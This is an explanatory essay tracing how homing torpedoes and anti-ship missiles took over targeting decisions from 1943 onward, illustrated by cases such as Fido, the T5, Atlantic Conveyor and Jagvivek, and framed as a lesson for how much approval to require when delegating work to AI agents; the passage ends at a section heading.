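# How homing weapons took over targeting decisions, and what that suggests about delegating to AI agents

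## What a seeker does and which decisions a strike contains

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb, shell or torpedo that can correct its course after launch. A homing weapon does this with a seeker, which consists of a sensor and a processor and is usually in the weapon's nose. The seeker detects sound, heat, light or radar waves coming from a target and steers the weapon towards their source. Homing torpedoes entered combat in 1943, and armed forces have since built seekers into weapons against aircraft, ships, radars and tanks.

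Armed forces adopted homing weapons for their accuracy. Half of the bombs that US aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from the aim point, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), a paper by a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work puts the average miss of today's guided weapons at tens of feet or less, whatever the range. Forces therefore need fewer weapons and smaller warheads, and do less damage around the target.

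A seeker can also find the wrong object, and it often operates when nobody is watching. Over eight decades, some of the choices an operator used to make during an attack have passed to the sensor, to the rules that engineers programmed into it, or to a planner who set limits in advance. Diplomats and military lawyers have argued about that transfer for more than ten years. It now interests people outside the field too, because companies and individuals are handing work to AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, for example by running commands or editing files) and must decide how often an agent should stop and ask for approval.

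### Three kinds of guidance

Under remote guidance, a person steers the weapon until impact. *Precision-Guided Munitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) describes American guided bombs of the 1940s that relied on television signals and a crew in a chase aircraft, who controlled the bomb until it struck. With the TOW anti-tank missile, the gunner keeps a sight on the tank, and corrections reach the missile through a thin wire that unreels behind it. A gunner who notices a mistake in mid-flight can still steer the missile away, but has to stay in view of the target and attend to one missile at a time.

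The Paveway laser-guided bomb, which dates from the Vietnam War, is an ordinary bomb with a seeker on the nose and a steering kit on the tail. Someone in the aircraft, in another aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the bomb homes on the reflected light. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Laser Designation Operations* (1999) explains that the laser and seeker share a code, so that the seeker tracks only the spot meant for it, and that some weapons need the light for the whole flight while others need it only at the end. The seeker cannot tell a tank from a bus, and simply follows the spot to wherever a person has decided to put it. The method worked well from early on. An Air Force study counted 5,107 direct hits from the more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs that US forces used in 1972, according to the Congressional Research Service.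 Some air defence missiles use the same principle with radar, following the reflection of a beam that a ground station keeps on the aircraft.

In the remaining arrangement, the weapon's own seeker finds and follows the target without help. The American Sidewinder air-to-air missile, first used in combat in 1958, homes on heat. Its seeker is passive, so it only receives. An active seeker sends out its own signal, usually radar, and picks up the echo. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that active seekers are more accurate but often heavier, shorter in range and easier for an enemy to detect. For that reason, some weapons switch them on only for terminal guidance, the last part of the flight. Many weapons with their own seekers are fire-and-forget, meaning that they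 need nothing from the operator after launch. The operator can turn away or attack something else. Hitting the right target then depends on discrimination, the seeker's ability to tell the intended target from decoys, civilians and friendly forces.

Unlike all of these, a satellite-guided bomb flies to coordinates that a person chose before release, and it hits that point whether or not the target is still there.

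Experts disagree on how to classify the laser-guided bomb. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) groups it with wire-guided missiles as "manually guided" and exempts both from its rules. Work lists laser-guided weapons among fire-and-forget ones. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, groups the laser-guided bomb with the satellite-guided bomb as a weapon that goes to a place. The directive's grouping is the most useful for tracing decisions, because a person can keep choosing the point of impact while the bomb falls.

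### Lock-on and the acquisition basket

Lock-on is the moment a seeker begins to track one object. With lock-on before launch, this happens while the weapon is still on the aircraft or in its tube, so the operator can check what the seeker is tracking before firing. The weapon may later lose the target or follow a decoy, but at launch it is tracking the object the operator intended.

With lock-on after launch, the operator fires towards an area, the weapon navigates there, and its seeker picks up a target on the way. This allows attacks on targets beyond the seeker's range. It also lets an aircraft carry missiles in an internal bay, where a seeker has no view out.

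Scharre and Horowitz work through such a shot in air combat. At long range the pilot never sees the other aircraft, even in an image. A computer displays a radar contact, and the pilot decides whether to attack it based on its altitude and speed, electronic identification signals and the general situation. The pilot then launches a missile that has no data on that particular aircraft. The missile flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker and homes in on an object that matches its parameters. The pilot is responsible for firing so that no other matching object will be in the seeker's view.

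Once the seeker switches on, it searches an area called the acquisition basket. The missile may hit anything in the basket that fits the target description, so the operator selects a target by arranging for it to be the only match there. The US Department of Defense accepts this as human selection as long as crews follow tactics that "maximize the probability" of having only selected targets in the basket. It therefore classifies such missiles as semi-autonomous (meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected) rather than autonomous (able to select and engage targets without further intervention).

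That probability depends partly on the delay between when the crew last located the ship and when the seeker switches on. If the ship can travel at speed *v* and the delay is *t*, it may be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, with an area of π(*vt*)². For a ship making 30 knots, a delay of ten minutes gives a radius of five nautical miles and an area of about 79 square nautical miles. Doubling the delay to twenty minutes doubles the radius to ten miles and quadruples the area to about 314 square miles, which leaves more room for ships that the crew didn't know about.

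The same quantities distinguish a homing missile from a loitering munition, which flies over an area and waits for a target. Scharre and Horowitz grant that the loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than the missile's, and that both may recognise only a class of object. They argue that the missile has so little time and so narrow a view that firing it without a known target would waste it, so the operator must know the target first. This argument is sound for short flights but weakens as missiles gain range and endurance, because a missile that can search for a while may find a target even if the operator has only a rough idea of what is out there.

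### Five decisions in one strike

An attack involves many tasks. Scharre and Horowitz list about ten, from acquiring and tracking a target to detonation, and few people mind if a machine does the steering. Five decisions bear on who controls the use of force:

1. what kind of thing the weapon may attack, such as warships or armoured vehicles;
2. which particular object it attacks;
3. when it attacks;
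4. where it may search, and for how long;
5. whether to call the attack off.

The US directive links the limits on searching to the power to stop. A weapon should complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it should break off or get further input from an operator.

An aircrew might be ordered to sink an enemy missile boat as it leaves a harbour that fishing vessels also use. The crew could carry either a laser-guided bomb or a lock-on-after-launch missile with no data link.

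| Decision | Laser-guided bomb | Lock-on-after-launch missile |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of thing | The commander, through orders and rules of engagement | The commander, and also whoever wrote the target description that the seeker applies |
| Which object | The person holding the laser on the boat | The crew intends one boat; the seeker's readings settle which vessel in the basket the missile follows |
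| When | The crew, at release | The crew chooses the launch; lock-on comes whenever the seeker detects something that fits |
| Where and for how long | No search takes place | The crew or a planner sets where the seeker switches on; its field of view and the missile's fuel set the rest |
| Whether to call it off | The person with the laser, who can move the spot while the bomb still has room to turn | Nobody, once the missile has left |

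If a trawler crosses the boat's path after launch, a crew using the bomb can see it and shift the laser spot to open water, so that the bomb lands away from both vessels. With the missile, the trawler may enter the basket when the crew can no longer intervene, and its survival then depends on how well the seeker distinguishes it from the boat. The crew picked the same boat in both cases, but with the missile their choice holds only if what they believed about the basket at launch is still true at lock-on.

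Homing did not take away the power to abort a strike. Scharre and Horowitz point out that nobody could recall a slingstone or an arrow either, and that calling off a projectile in flight became possible only with guided weapons that carry a communications link. Many homing weapons now have such a link. The fair comparison for each new weapon is therefore with the weapon it replaced, not with an operator who could see and stop everything.

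Scharre and Horowitz also avoid the word "decision" for what a weapon does, because it raises questions about machine intelligence and free will. This report avoids those questions by saying that a decision has moved to the weapon when a sensor reading and a programmed rule determine something that a person would otherwise have decided at the time. Decisions can also move from one person to another, or from the moment of attack to an earlier one. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that for the few loitering weapons that can attack without an operator, people set the target category, area and loitering time beforehand. Those people exercise control, but they do so before they know what will be in the area.

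A weapon's technical capabilities don't by themselves determine which decisions it makes and which a person makes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack on its own, though its maker says an operator must approve each engagement.

### The claim under test

Scholars dispute whether human oversight eroded through small, accepted steps. On this account, each new weapon took over slightly more than the last, and people accepted it because they had accepted its predecessor. The total was a loss of human control that nobody had chosen outright. If this is right, anyone who grants an AI agent one more permission at a time risks losing control in the same way.

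Work comes close to the first half of the claim when writing that American forces "long ago gave weapons their proxy" for the last stage of an attack, in which the weapon picks out its target and strikes it, especially when the crew can't see the target directly. Work sees no erosion of control in this, because a person still picks the target or group of targets and the weapons have proved reliable. Scharre and Horowitz go further and argue that guided weapons gave people more control over force, since an air force can now hit one building where it once bombed a city. Their point about effects is strong, but it doesn't answer the claim, because a missile can precisely hit whatever its seeker is tracking even when the crew has less say than before in what that is.

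Three questions help sort the evidence for each weapon, from the torpedoes of 1943 to the drones now flying over Ukraine: which of the five decisions moved to the weapon, what restraint replaced the operator, and what changed after the weapon hit the wrong target.

The restraint matters because a decision can move from a person to a weapon without any loss of oversight. Work describes CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. Anchored in deep water, it would detect a hostile submarine and release a homing torpedo without a person involved. A person on watch might have added little, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

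Several kinds of cases would count against the claim. One is a decision that went back to people. The South Korean firm DODAAM built its Super aEgis II, an automatic gun turret, to carry out every step of an engagement by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the firm added a mode in which an operator must unlock the gun and give the order to fire. According to DODAAM, every customer uses that mode. Another is a working weapon that a military turned down. The US successfully tested LOCAAS, a small loitering munition for hunting missile launchers, but it never entered service. In Work's account, defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, particularly as the search grew wider or longer. Boulanin and Verbruggen also mention technical problems and cost, so that risk may not have been the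 only reason.

The claim would also be weaker if governments had made the large transfers of targeting decisions openly, after reviewing the risks, or if errors had regularly led to tighter limits. Supporting evidence would include cases where officials justified a weapon by pointing to its predecessor, search areas grew without a new review, or the rules stayed the same after a weapon hit the wrong thing.

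The evidence is biased towards the claim because weapons that reached combat left battle reports, inquiries and manuals, while a cancelled project may leave little more than a budget line. A history of the weapons that forces used will therefore tend to show acceptance, and researchers have to search deliberately for refusals.

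## Acoustic homing torpedoes, 1943–1945

In 1942 Allied aircraft could find German submarines (U-boats) on the surface but rarely managed to sink them. A U-boat that spotted an aircraft dived, and the crew overhead had to guess where it had gone. To sink it, a standard US depth bomb had to explode within about 20 feet of the centre line of the hull. One minute after diving, the U-boat could be anywhere in an area of about 270,000 square feet, or two and a half hectares. Those figures come from *Attacks by Aircraft*, a chapter of *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, a US Navy report that Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) edited. The chapter also sorts attacks by US aircraft in the Atlantic and Mediterranean by how long the submarine had been under water. The percentages are the share of attacks that sank or damaged it:

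| Submarine when attacked | July–December 1942 | January–July 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully surfaced | 41% of 17 attacks | 37% of 52 attacks |
| Under for up to 15 seconds | 3% of 38 | 18% of 11 |
| Under for 15 to 30 seconds | 4% of 25 | none of 11 |
| Under for more than 30 seconds | none of 34 | none of 9 |

### Fido and its depth limit

In late 1941 the US Navy asked government scientists whether they could build a small air-dropped torpedo that would find a submerged submarine by sound. They built the Mark 24, nicknamed Fido, which Work describes as the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions in its attack. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, from a history of US torpedoes, says the first submarine it sank was U-640, attacked by a US flying boat on 14 May 1943. Other accounts say it was U-657, or credit a British aircraft that fatally damaged U-456 the day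 before with the first success.

Fido carried four underwater microphones, called hydrophones, on the left, right, top and bottom of its midsection. The torpedo's body blocked sound from the far side, so a submarine to the left produced a stronger signal in the left hydrophone. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other and turned the rudder towards the stronger side, by an angle proportional to the difference. A second circuit did the same for up and down. Most of the sound came from bubbles collapsing around the submarine's propellers. Allied propellers made the same noise, and the circuits compared only loudness, so Fido could not distinguish Allied vessels from enemy ones.

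Fido's designers used depth instead. After entering the water, Fido searched at a fixed depth until it picked up a strong enough sound. If it rose above about 40 feet while homing, the depth control overrode the hydrophones and took it back down. This kept Fido away from ships and surfaced submarines, but not from submerged Allied submarines, which could be protected only if the aircrew knew where they were.

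Allied aircraft also did not drop homing torpedoes while working with surface ships against the same submarine. This rule and the depth limit did not prevent every accident. The Naval Submarine League reports that a homing torpedo chased the British escort carrier HMS Biter, which led to the line "BITER bitten by FIDO". Other accounts describe a crash. *HMS Biter*, a chronology of the ship's service, records that a Swordfish biplane ditched alongside on 16 November 1943 and its wreckage damaged the rudder. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), the crash released the aircraft's torpedo, which exploded against the rudder and caused damage that took four weeks to repair. If a torpedo did hit the rudder, it did so well above 40 feet, so the depth limit did not protect the ship.

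The US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group counted Fido's results in August 1946. Allied aircraft had launched 340 of the torpedoes, 204 at submarines, and had sunk 37 submarines and damaged 18. The sinking rate for torpedoes launched at submarines was 18%, compared with 9.5% for depth charges dropped from aircraft. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, puts the success rate of depth charges at 5% of attacks in the first few months of the war. According to WW2DB's *Mark 24 file photo*, Fido did so well that the Navy cut its order from 10,000 to 4,000.

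These averages understate the difference. Depth bombs dropped by aircraft succeeded mostly against submarines on the surface or just leaving it, where Fido could not attack. Fido's successes were against submerged submarines, and depth bombs had achieved nothing in 43 attempts against submarines that had been down for more than half a minute. The count of 37 may be off by a few boats. McKee (1991) explains in *Some Revisionist History in the Battle of the Atlantic* that British researchers had compared Allied records with German and Italian ones and changed sixty wartime findings on submarine losses, about 9% of the boats sunk in the Atlantic battle.

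### The T5 and the boat that fired it

U-boats fired the German T5, which the British called the Gnat, mainly at convoy escorts. An escort is small and fast and often heads straight for the submarine, so it is hard to hit with a torpedo that can only run straight. Its speed also makes it loud. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, another chapter of the US Navy report, estimates that such a torpedo could home on a ship making 15 knots from about five times as far away as on the same ship making 7 knots. Loudness was therefore a rough way to pick out the escorts among slow merchant ships.

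The crew aimed the T5 on a collision course with the ship they had chosen. Once the torpedo's two hydrophones were steering it, a difference of about 2 decibels between them was enough to swing the rudder hard over towards the louder side. Before firing, the crew also set a switch for what the torpedo would do if it lost the sound. It kept circling if fired from ahead of the target, and returned to its original course if fired from behind.

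This gave the T5 a long, narrow acquisition basket. According to *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a British wartime intelligence summary, the torpedo had a range of about 6,000 yards and would respond to an escort making 15 knots from about 300 yards away. A full run would sweep a strip 600 yards wide and some 5,500 yards long, roughly one square mile. When the US Navy tested captured T5s in October 1944, one homed on a destroyer escort from more than 600 yards, which would double the area. Any ship in that strip with its propellers turning might draw the torpedo away from the ship the crew had aimed at.

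The nearest propellers at launch were the U-boat's own, so the T5's hydrophones did not steer it for the first 500 metres. The Allies learned this from a firing table they recovered from a scuttled U-boat. German command also ordered crews to dive to 60 metres and go silent after firing. According to the British summary, a T5 aimed at an escort was expected to run about 15 feet deep, so a boat that obeyed was both quiet and far below the torpedo's path. These measures protected the submarine that had fired, but not another U-boat on the surface nearby or a neutral ship.

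U-boats first used the T5 on 20–22 September 1943, against convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. A German war order claimed 12 escorts sunk, but the Allies had lost three, at least two of them to acoustic torpedoes. Diving may explain part of the exaggeration. Crews that dived for safety couldn't watch their torpedo arrive and could only listen for an explosion. Several Allied ships reported explosions in their wakes, which the crews could have mistaken for hits.

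Gregory, in *Surface Ships defences*, cites German records of 464 T5 firings and 77 hits, while other tallies give about 650 firings. Allied analysts, who mostly knew only of torpedoes that hit, counted 51 probable hits, 32 on anti-submarine ships and 19 on merchant ships. Crews also fired T5s at merchant ships on purpose, so those 19 hits were not necessarily mistakes.

The T5 would follow almost any loud noise, so Allied escorts towed noisemakers about 200 yards astern, typically pairs of steel bars or pipes that banged together as water flowed between them. The noisemakers gave good protection in 20 trial runs with captured T5s, but seven of the 32 anti-submarine ships that T5s probably hit were towing one, in some cases in poor condition. The US Navy chapter mentions a report that German crews had orders not to fire near a noisemaker unless they were almost in the target's wake. If that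 is right, the Germans did tighten their firing rules because the weapon kept following the wrong object, though their purpose was to avoid wasting torpedoes.

### Did T5s sink their own U-boats?

A T5 could circle back on the submarine that fired it, and one forced U-862 to crash-dive. Some histories say that T5s also sank the submarines that fired them, usually naming U-972 and U-377. Those two cases are much less certain, and neither is good evidence that a homing weapon killed the crew that fired it.

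German U-boat command's records don't settle the matter. *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1944) still listed both boats at sea on 16 January 1944, but that shows only where headquarters believed them to be. McKee's account of U-311 shows that such a belief could persist after a boat had sunk. U-311 sent its last message on 2 April 1944. According to later research, two Canadian frigates sank it on 22 April, while command was still waiting for news. Headquarters presumed it lost only by 10 May.

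Losses to torpedoes from submarines are especially hard to prove because, as McKee notes, a hit usually left no survivors and the attacker was reluctant to surface and look. Later research changed several such findings. The US Navy had credited its submarine Herring with sinking U-163 in March 1943, but the credit now belongs to the Canadian corvette Prescott. The researchers concluded that Herring had fired two torpedoes at Spanish fishing trawlers. McKee calls such mistaken identifications fairly common, given the poor view from a submarine's low bridge. These human errors belong in any comparison with hydrophone errors.

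Research has also confirmed that one U-boat, U-132, was sunk by its own attack, though no homing torpedo was involved. The British had credited aircraft with sinking it on 5 November 1942. It was actually lost two days earlier, when its torpedo set off the cargo of an ammunition ship and the explosion sank both vessels.

The doubt about U-972 also weakens what would otherwise be a clear case of an accident leading to a tighter limit. On one account, German command issued the order to dive and go silent after the loss of U-972 and the near miss on U-862, but nobody has confirmed the U-972 sinking.

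### How sudden the change was

On the American side, the decision about what to hit passed from crew to weapon in a single step. A depth bomb explodes where its crew puts it, whereas a Fido crew chose where to start the search and left the rest to the torpedo. Neither weapon could be called back once dropped. Fido took 17 months to go from first concept to first sinking, and the Navy knew what it was getting, since the requirements that scientists drew up in December 1941 included acoustic homing "with greatest possible range". Bell Telephone Laboratories alone made 192 test runs in the water between April and October 1942. The case for Fido was that U-boats had been sinking more than 170,000 tons of Allied shipping a month and aircraft were doing little to stop them. That case didn't depend on people having already accepted a similar weapon.

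The acceptance was open only within government and the armed forces, so the public had no opportunity to object. The Navy called Fido a mine to hide what it could do, and according to WW2DB, the weapon stayed classified until well after the war.

In Germany the change was more gradual. From 1942 U-boats carried torpedoes that ran straight for a set distance and then turned back and forth through a convoy until they hit something or ran out of power. British officers called this "browning" a convoy, meaning firing into the mass of ships without picking one. Crews using these torpedoes had given up the choice of which ship to hit before they had homing torpedoes. The T5 restored some of that choice, because it tended to go for the fast, loud escort that the crew wanted to sink. At the end of 1943, a typical U-boat carried both kinds, with four T5s and eight other electric torpedoes, most of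 which could run a pattern. German crews were therefore used to firing without knowing which ship they would hit, but they did not lose control over that choice steadily.

The Mark 27, Fido's successor, fits the small-steps account better. It was a version of Fido that submarines could fire at escorts. Engineers added wooden rails so that it fitted a torpedo tube, and controls for launching it. They also replaced the ceiling with a floor, a depth below which the torpedo would not home, so that it would not attack the submarine that had fired it. They changed little else. The ceiling had made Fido acceptable by keeping it away from every ship on the surface, including friendly and neutral ones. Engineers removed it within about a year because the Mark 27 had to attack surface ships. The same kind of seeker was now searching among ships, and avoiding the wrong one depended on what the submarine's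 crew knew about the surrounding traffic. Submarines fired 106 of these torpedoes at enemy escorts, sinking 24 ships and damaging nine.

In 1945 the US Navy extended homing from torpedoes to airborne weapons with the Bat, which Work describes as the first autonomous, radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb used in combat. The Bat steered by radar echoes from a ship, where the torpedoes had used propeller noise. An echo is no better than propeller noise for telling whose ship it is, so the Bat also depended on the crew launching it to know what else was in the area. The same was true of later anti-ship missiles that relied on a limited search area.

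## Anti-ship missiles that search for their target after launch

In 1967 Soviet-built Styx missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat. The loss shocked senior US naval officers, who had not taken anti-ship missiles seriously. The US Navy sped up work on its own missile, Harpoon, which entered service in 1977. Harpoon and the French Exocet home on radar echoes, as the wartime Bat did, but crews can fire them at ships beyond the horizon.

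Both missiles fly most of the way with the seeker off. The crew or the aircraft's radar supplies the target's position before launch. The missile heads there by inertial guidance, working out its own position from its measured movements, while an altimeter keeps it a few metres above the waves. Near the target's expected position, the missile switches on its radar seeker, which searches for an echo to home on.

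Switching the seeker on late gives the enemy little warning. It also protects every ship the missile passes on the way, since the missile can't home on anything while its seeker is off. The switch-on point serves the same purpose as Fido's depth limit, but it protects bystanders only if the crew knows how far away the target is.

### Firing along a bearing

The crew often doesn't know where the target is. A warship can detect another ship's radar transmissions without revealing itself, but a single receiver shows only the direction they come from. In Operation Praying Mantis, a US naval battle with Iran in April 1988, the US commander spread the ships out in a line, 6,000 yards (about three nautical miles) apart, so that two of them could take bearings on the same Iranian radar, according to an account on the history site Weapons and Warfare. The transmitter lay where the two bearings crossed.

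Small errors in the bearings cause large errors in the range. If the ships are a distance *b* apart and the target is at range *R*, an error of *e* radians in one bearing shifts the estimated range by about *R*²*e*/*b*. With three miles between the ships, an error of one degree shifts the estimate by about five miles for a target 30 miles away and about 21 miles for a target 60 miles away.

A crew that doesn't know the target's range can still fire along its bearing, but the seeker then has to switch on early and keep searching. If the seeker sweeps a strip 10 miles wide and the crew knows the target is 50 miles away, it can start searching five miles short of that point and stop five miles beyond it, covering 100 square miles. If the crew knows only that the target is between 10 and 60 miles away, the seeker may have to search 500 square miles. It may also find another ship first. If there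 is a freighter 20 miles out and a warship at 50, a seeker that homes on the first large echo it detects will go for the freighter.

A crew may also fire at a target that doesn't exist. In 1986 the cruiser USS Yorktown fired two Harpoons off Libya, and early reports said it had hit a patrol boat. Action reports later indicated that the contact may have been false and that the missiles hit nothing. If so, the crew made the mistake before either seeker switched on. Such a mistake only wastes missiles on an empty sea, but in a shipping lane any ship the seekers found would be one the crew hadn't meant to attack.

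### A thirty-minute flight

At long range, the target can move far from its original position during the missile's flight, even if the crew knew that position exactly at launch. A missile that flies 250 nautical miles at 500 knots takes 30 minutes to arrive. In that time a 30-knot ship can move 15 nautical miles, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about 707 square nautical miles (π × 15²). For a ten-minute flight, as in the earlier example, the circle is only about 79 square nautical miles.

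The danger to other ships depends on how many are in the circle. The table below compares the two flights at three densities of merchant shipping, assuming that the merchant ships are scattered at random and that the seeker detects every ship in the circle and is equally likely to lock on to any of them. If the circle holds *m* merchant ships on average, the chance of hitting the intended warship is (1 − e^−*m*)/*m*.

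| Merchant ships | Average number in the circle, 10-minute flight | Average number in the circle, 30-minute flight | Chance of hitting the warship, 10-minute flight | Chance of hitting the warship, 30-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 square miles | 0.08 | 0.7 | 96% | 72% |
| One per 500 square miles | 0.16 | 1.4 | 93% | 54% |
| One per 100 square miles | 0.8 | 7.1 | 69% | 14% |

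In the busiest of these seas, the longer shot would hit a merchant ship about six times in seven. Real seekers do better because they select some echoes over others, though the risk can rise where ships bunch together in lanes and near ports. The circle also assumes that the target's reported position is current at launch. If the report is already half an hour old, the area grows to about 2,800 square miles.

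If the crew can send the missile a new position five minutes before it arrives, the circle shrinks again, to about 20 square miles. The War Zone's *Navy's Old Harpoon Anti-Ship Missile To Get New Tricks* describes a two-way data link on the Block II+ Harpoon that lets operators retarget the missile in flight, so they keep a choice that earlier Harpoon crews gave up at launch. The US Navy introduced the Block II+ in 2017, forty years after the first Harpoons.

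Hitting a merchant ship is a mistake only if a force's orders forbid it. In the 1980s Iran and Iraq both attacked merchant ships on purpose. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *No Higher Honor* counts 283 Iraqi and 168 Iranian attacks on shipping by the end of 1987, which together killed 116 merchant sailors. The two governments, not any missile's seeker, had widened the list of permitted targets.

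### Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine naval aircraft each launched an Exocet at a group of British ships that included two aircraft carriers. The missiles hit Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. Twelve men died. According to Hansard (1982), the record of the British parliament, the lost cargo included three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters.

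Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, reconstructs the attack from the official Board of Inquiry report, ships' logs and witnesses' recollections. Brooks had served as an officer on the ship. In this account, Argentine forces estimated the carriers' position by tracking British Harrier jets as they flew back. The pilots flew in low with their radars off, then climbed twice to look briefly. They saw one small ship with two large ones behind it, and selected the largest, which was probably the carrier HMS Hermes. They launched their missiles within 30 miles of it and turned away. The missiles covered about ten miles a minute, and their seekers would have switched on about five miles from Hermes's expected position.

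On those figures, at most two and a half minutes passed between launch and switch-on. A 30-knot ship moves little more than a mile in that time, so the target could be anywhere in a circle of only about five square miles. Atlantic Conveyor was still hit, despite the recent position and short flight, because it was sailing so close to the carrier.

The British ships defended themselves with chaff, clouds of reflective strips that return a radar echo. The frigate HMS Ambuscade fired three rounds of it to one side of the missiles' path to create large false targets. Hermes also fired chaff and turned its bow towards the missiles to make its echo smaller. A lookout on Hermes saw a missile head straight for the ship, then swerve and hit Atlantic Conveyor. Brooks concludes that the seekers had probably locked on to chaff briefly, flown through it, lost the echo and searched again. Hermes and Atlantic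 Conveyor were then both ahead of them, and at least one seeker locked on to the container ship as the larger target.

The British government gave a different account. A defence minister told the House of Commons in April 1983 that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area, according to Hansard (1983). A secret briefing for the prime minister, written a week after the attack, placed Hermes safely behind another warship. But according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* catalogue, which summarises the situation report Hermes sent that evening, two Exocets were fired at Hermes. If Brooks is right, the pilots' chosen target was in the seekers' view and they still locked on to Atlantic Conveyor.

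Brooks also found a human error on the British side. The plan was for Atlantic Conveyor to turn its stern to any incoming missiles, because it carried cluster bombs and fuel further forward. The missiles came from a bearing of 310°, so the ship needed to steer 130°, a turn of 40 degrees to port from its course of 170°. Hermes instead ordered it to turn to port to 040°, which would leave it side-on to the missiles. Brooks suggests that somebody meant "port 40" and sent "port 040". According to *Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, a shorter online account of the same research, Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, agreed that the ship must have been turned the wrong way. He said he would have countermanded the order if he had known of it.

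The wrong order may have mattered less than Brooks thinks. The Board of Inquiry, as quoted on the blog Think Defence, found that the ship was still turning through about 090° when the missiles struck. According to the shorter account, the whole turn to 040° would have taken an estimated two minutes. If the ship turned at a steady rate, it would have passed the safe heading of 130° about 37 seconds before impact, when the missiles were some six miles away. It would then have been nearly stern-on at about the time the seekers switched on, and would have shown more of its side only as the missiles came closer. Brooks infers from the drift of the smoke that the ship was already close to 040° when the missiles hit. In that case it would have been far more exposed, since it was 695 feet long and only 92 feet wide.

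Whatever the effect of the order, no person chose between the two ships after the missiles had passed the chaff. The pilots had already picked a ship and left. The missiles continued their attack after losing their first lock, so the chaff that protected the warships left a ship without decoys in danger. Brooks writes that there had been no time to fit Atlantic Conveyor with chaff launchers or weapons. The Times' *Legal fears left Atlantic Conveyor defenceless* (2007) gives another reason, from declassified documents: defence ministry lawyers feared that fitting weapon systems to a commercial vessel was illegal.

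Woodward wrote in his war diary that it was probably not a good idea to use merchant vessels as spare targets unless they had chaff. Following this advice would protect ships without restricting the missiles. Argentina had little reason to restrict them either, since Atlantic Conveyor was carrying helicopters and munitions for British forces.

### Jagvivek and two later accidents

In December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 fired an unarmed Harpoon at an old target ship during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile instead hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek and killed a crewman. *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (Deseret News, 1988) quotes a Navy statement that the missile had been "fired close enough to the path of the merchant vessel" for its seeker to home in on the freighter.

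In the accident, the missile's seeker searched for a ship, found one and could not distinguish it from the intended target. The dispute was over how the freighter came to be there. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reports the Navy's position that the area was closed and that the Navy had issued a notice four days earlier. The freighter's captain said that the missile range had given him a course, and that 40 minutes before the missile hit he had heard he was clear of the danger area.

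A Navy spokesman gave Harpoon's nominal range as 65 miles and its speed as 684 miles an hour. The missile would fly that far in less than six minutes, while a freighter making 15 knots would cover only about a mile and a half. Jagvivek must therefore have been close to the missile's path when the pilot fired. The pilot could see neither ship, so Jagvivek's safety depended on somebody else having searched the area. The spokesman said such a search was standard practice and it would be "difficult to believe" that nobody had made one.

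If the captain was right, the all-clear was out of date, as a target report can be. A 15-knot ship travels ten miles in 40 minutes and may move from one danger area into another. The Navy opened an investigation and promised to examine the captain's claim. The safeguards it had described (the closed area, the warnings and the search before firing) all depended on people, and none was built into the missile. Nearly thirty years after the accident, the Navy added a data link to Harpoon, but it would have helped only if somebody had noticed the freighter during the missile's few minutes of flight.

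Anti-ship missiles have also hit vessels on their own side. In 2016 a Taiwanese Hsiung Feng III hit a fishing boat, and in 2020 an Iranian missile hit the Konarak, one of Iran's own navy ships. Nobody meant to attack either vessel, but a better seeker would have helped the fishing boat more than the Konarak. A fishing boat is much smaller than a warship, so a seeker could reject it on size, provided that its designers had set a minimum and the missile was not meant for small boats. A seeker designed to reject civilian ships would not have rejected a navy ship. Only people who knew where friendly ships were could have kept the Konarak out of the search area.

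### The first anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile had a range close to the calculation's 250 miles in the 1980s, and the Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. At that distance the firing ship's own radar can't detect the target, so the crew depends on a report from elsewhere, which goes out of date during the missile's half-hour flight. A captain who worked through the table would have had good reason to be unsure what the missile would hit.

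After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Navy no longer expected to fight a large enemy fleet in the open ocean. That explains the withdrawal more simply than a fear that the missile might attack the wrong thing, which was one reason US defence leaders turned down LOCAAS, a small loitering munition.

The Harpoon Block 1D, another missile of the same period, supports that explanation. It had a bigger fuel tank for longer range, and if its seeker found nothing at first, it could fly a clover-leaf pattern and search again. This made it more likely to find a target, but also more likely to find the wrong one. The manufacturer built few of them because a war with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had become unlikely. Doubt about what a Tomahawk would hit may well have made that missile easier to give up. But giving it up is weak evidence that the Navy rejected long searches on principle,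 because the Navy had been willing to field the Tomahawk while it still expected to fight the Soviet fleet.

### LRASM and the current maritime Tomahawk

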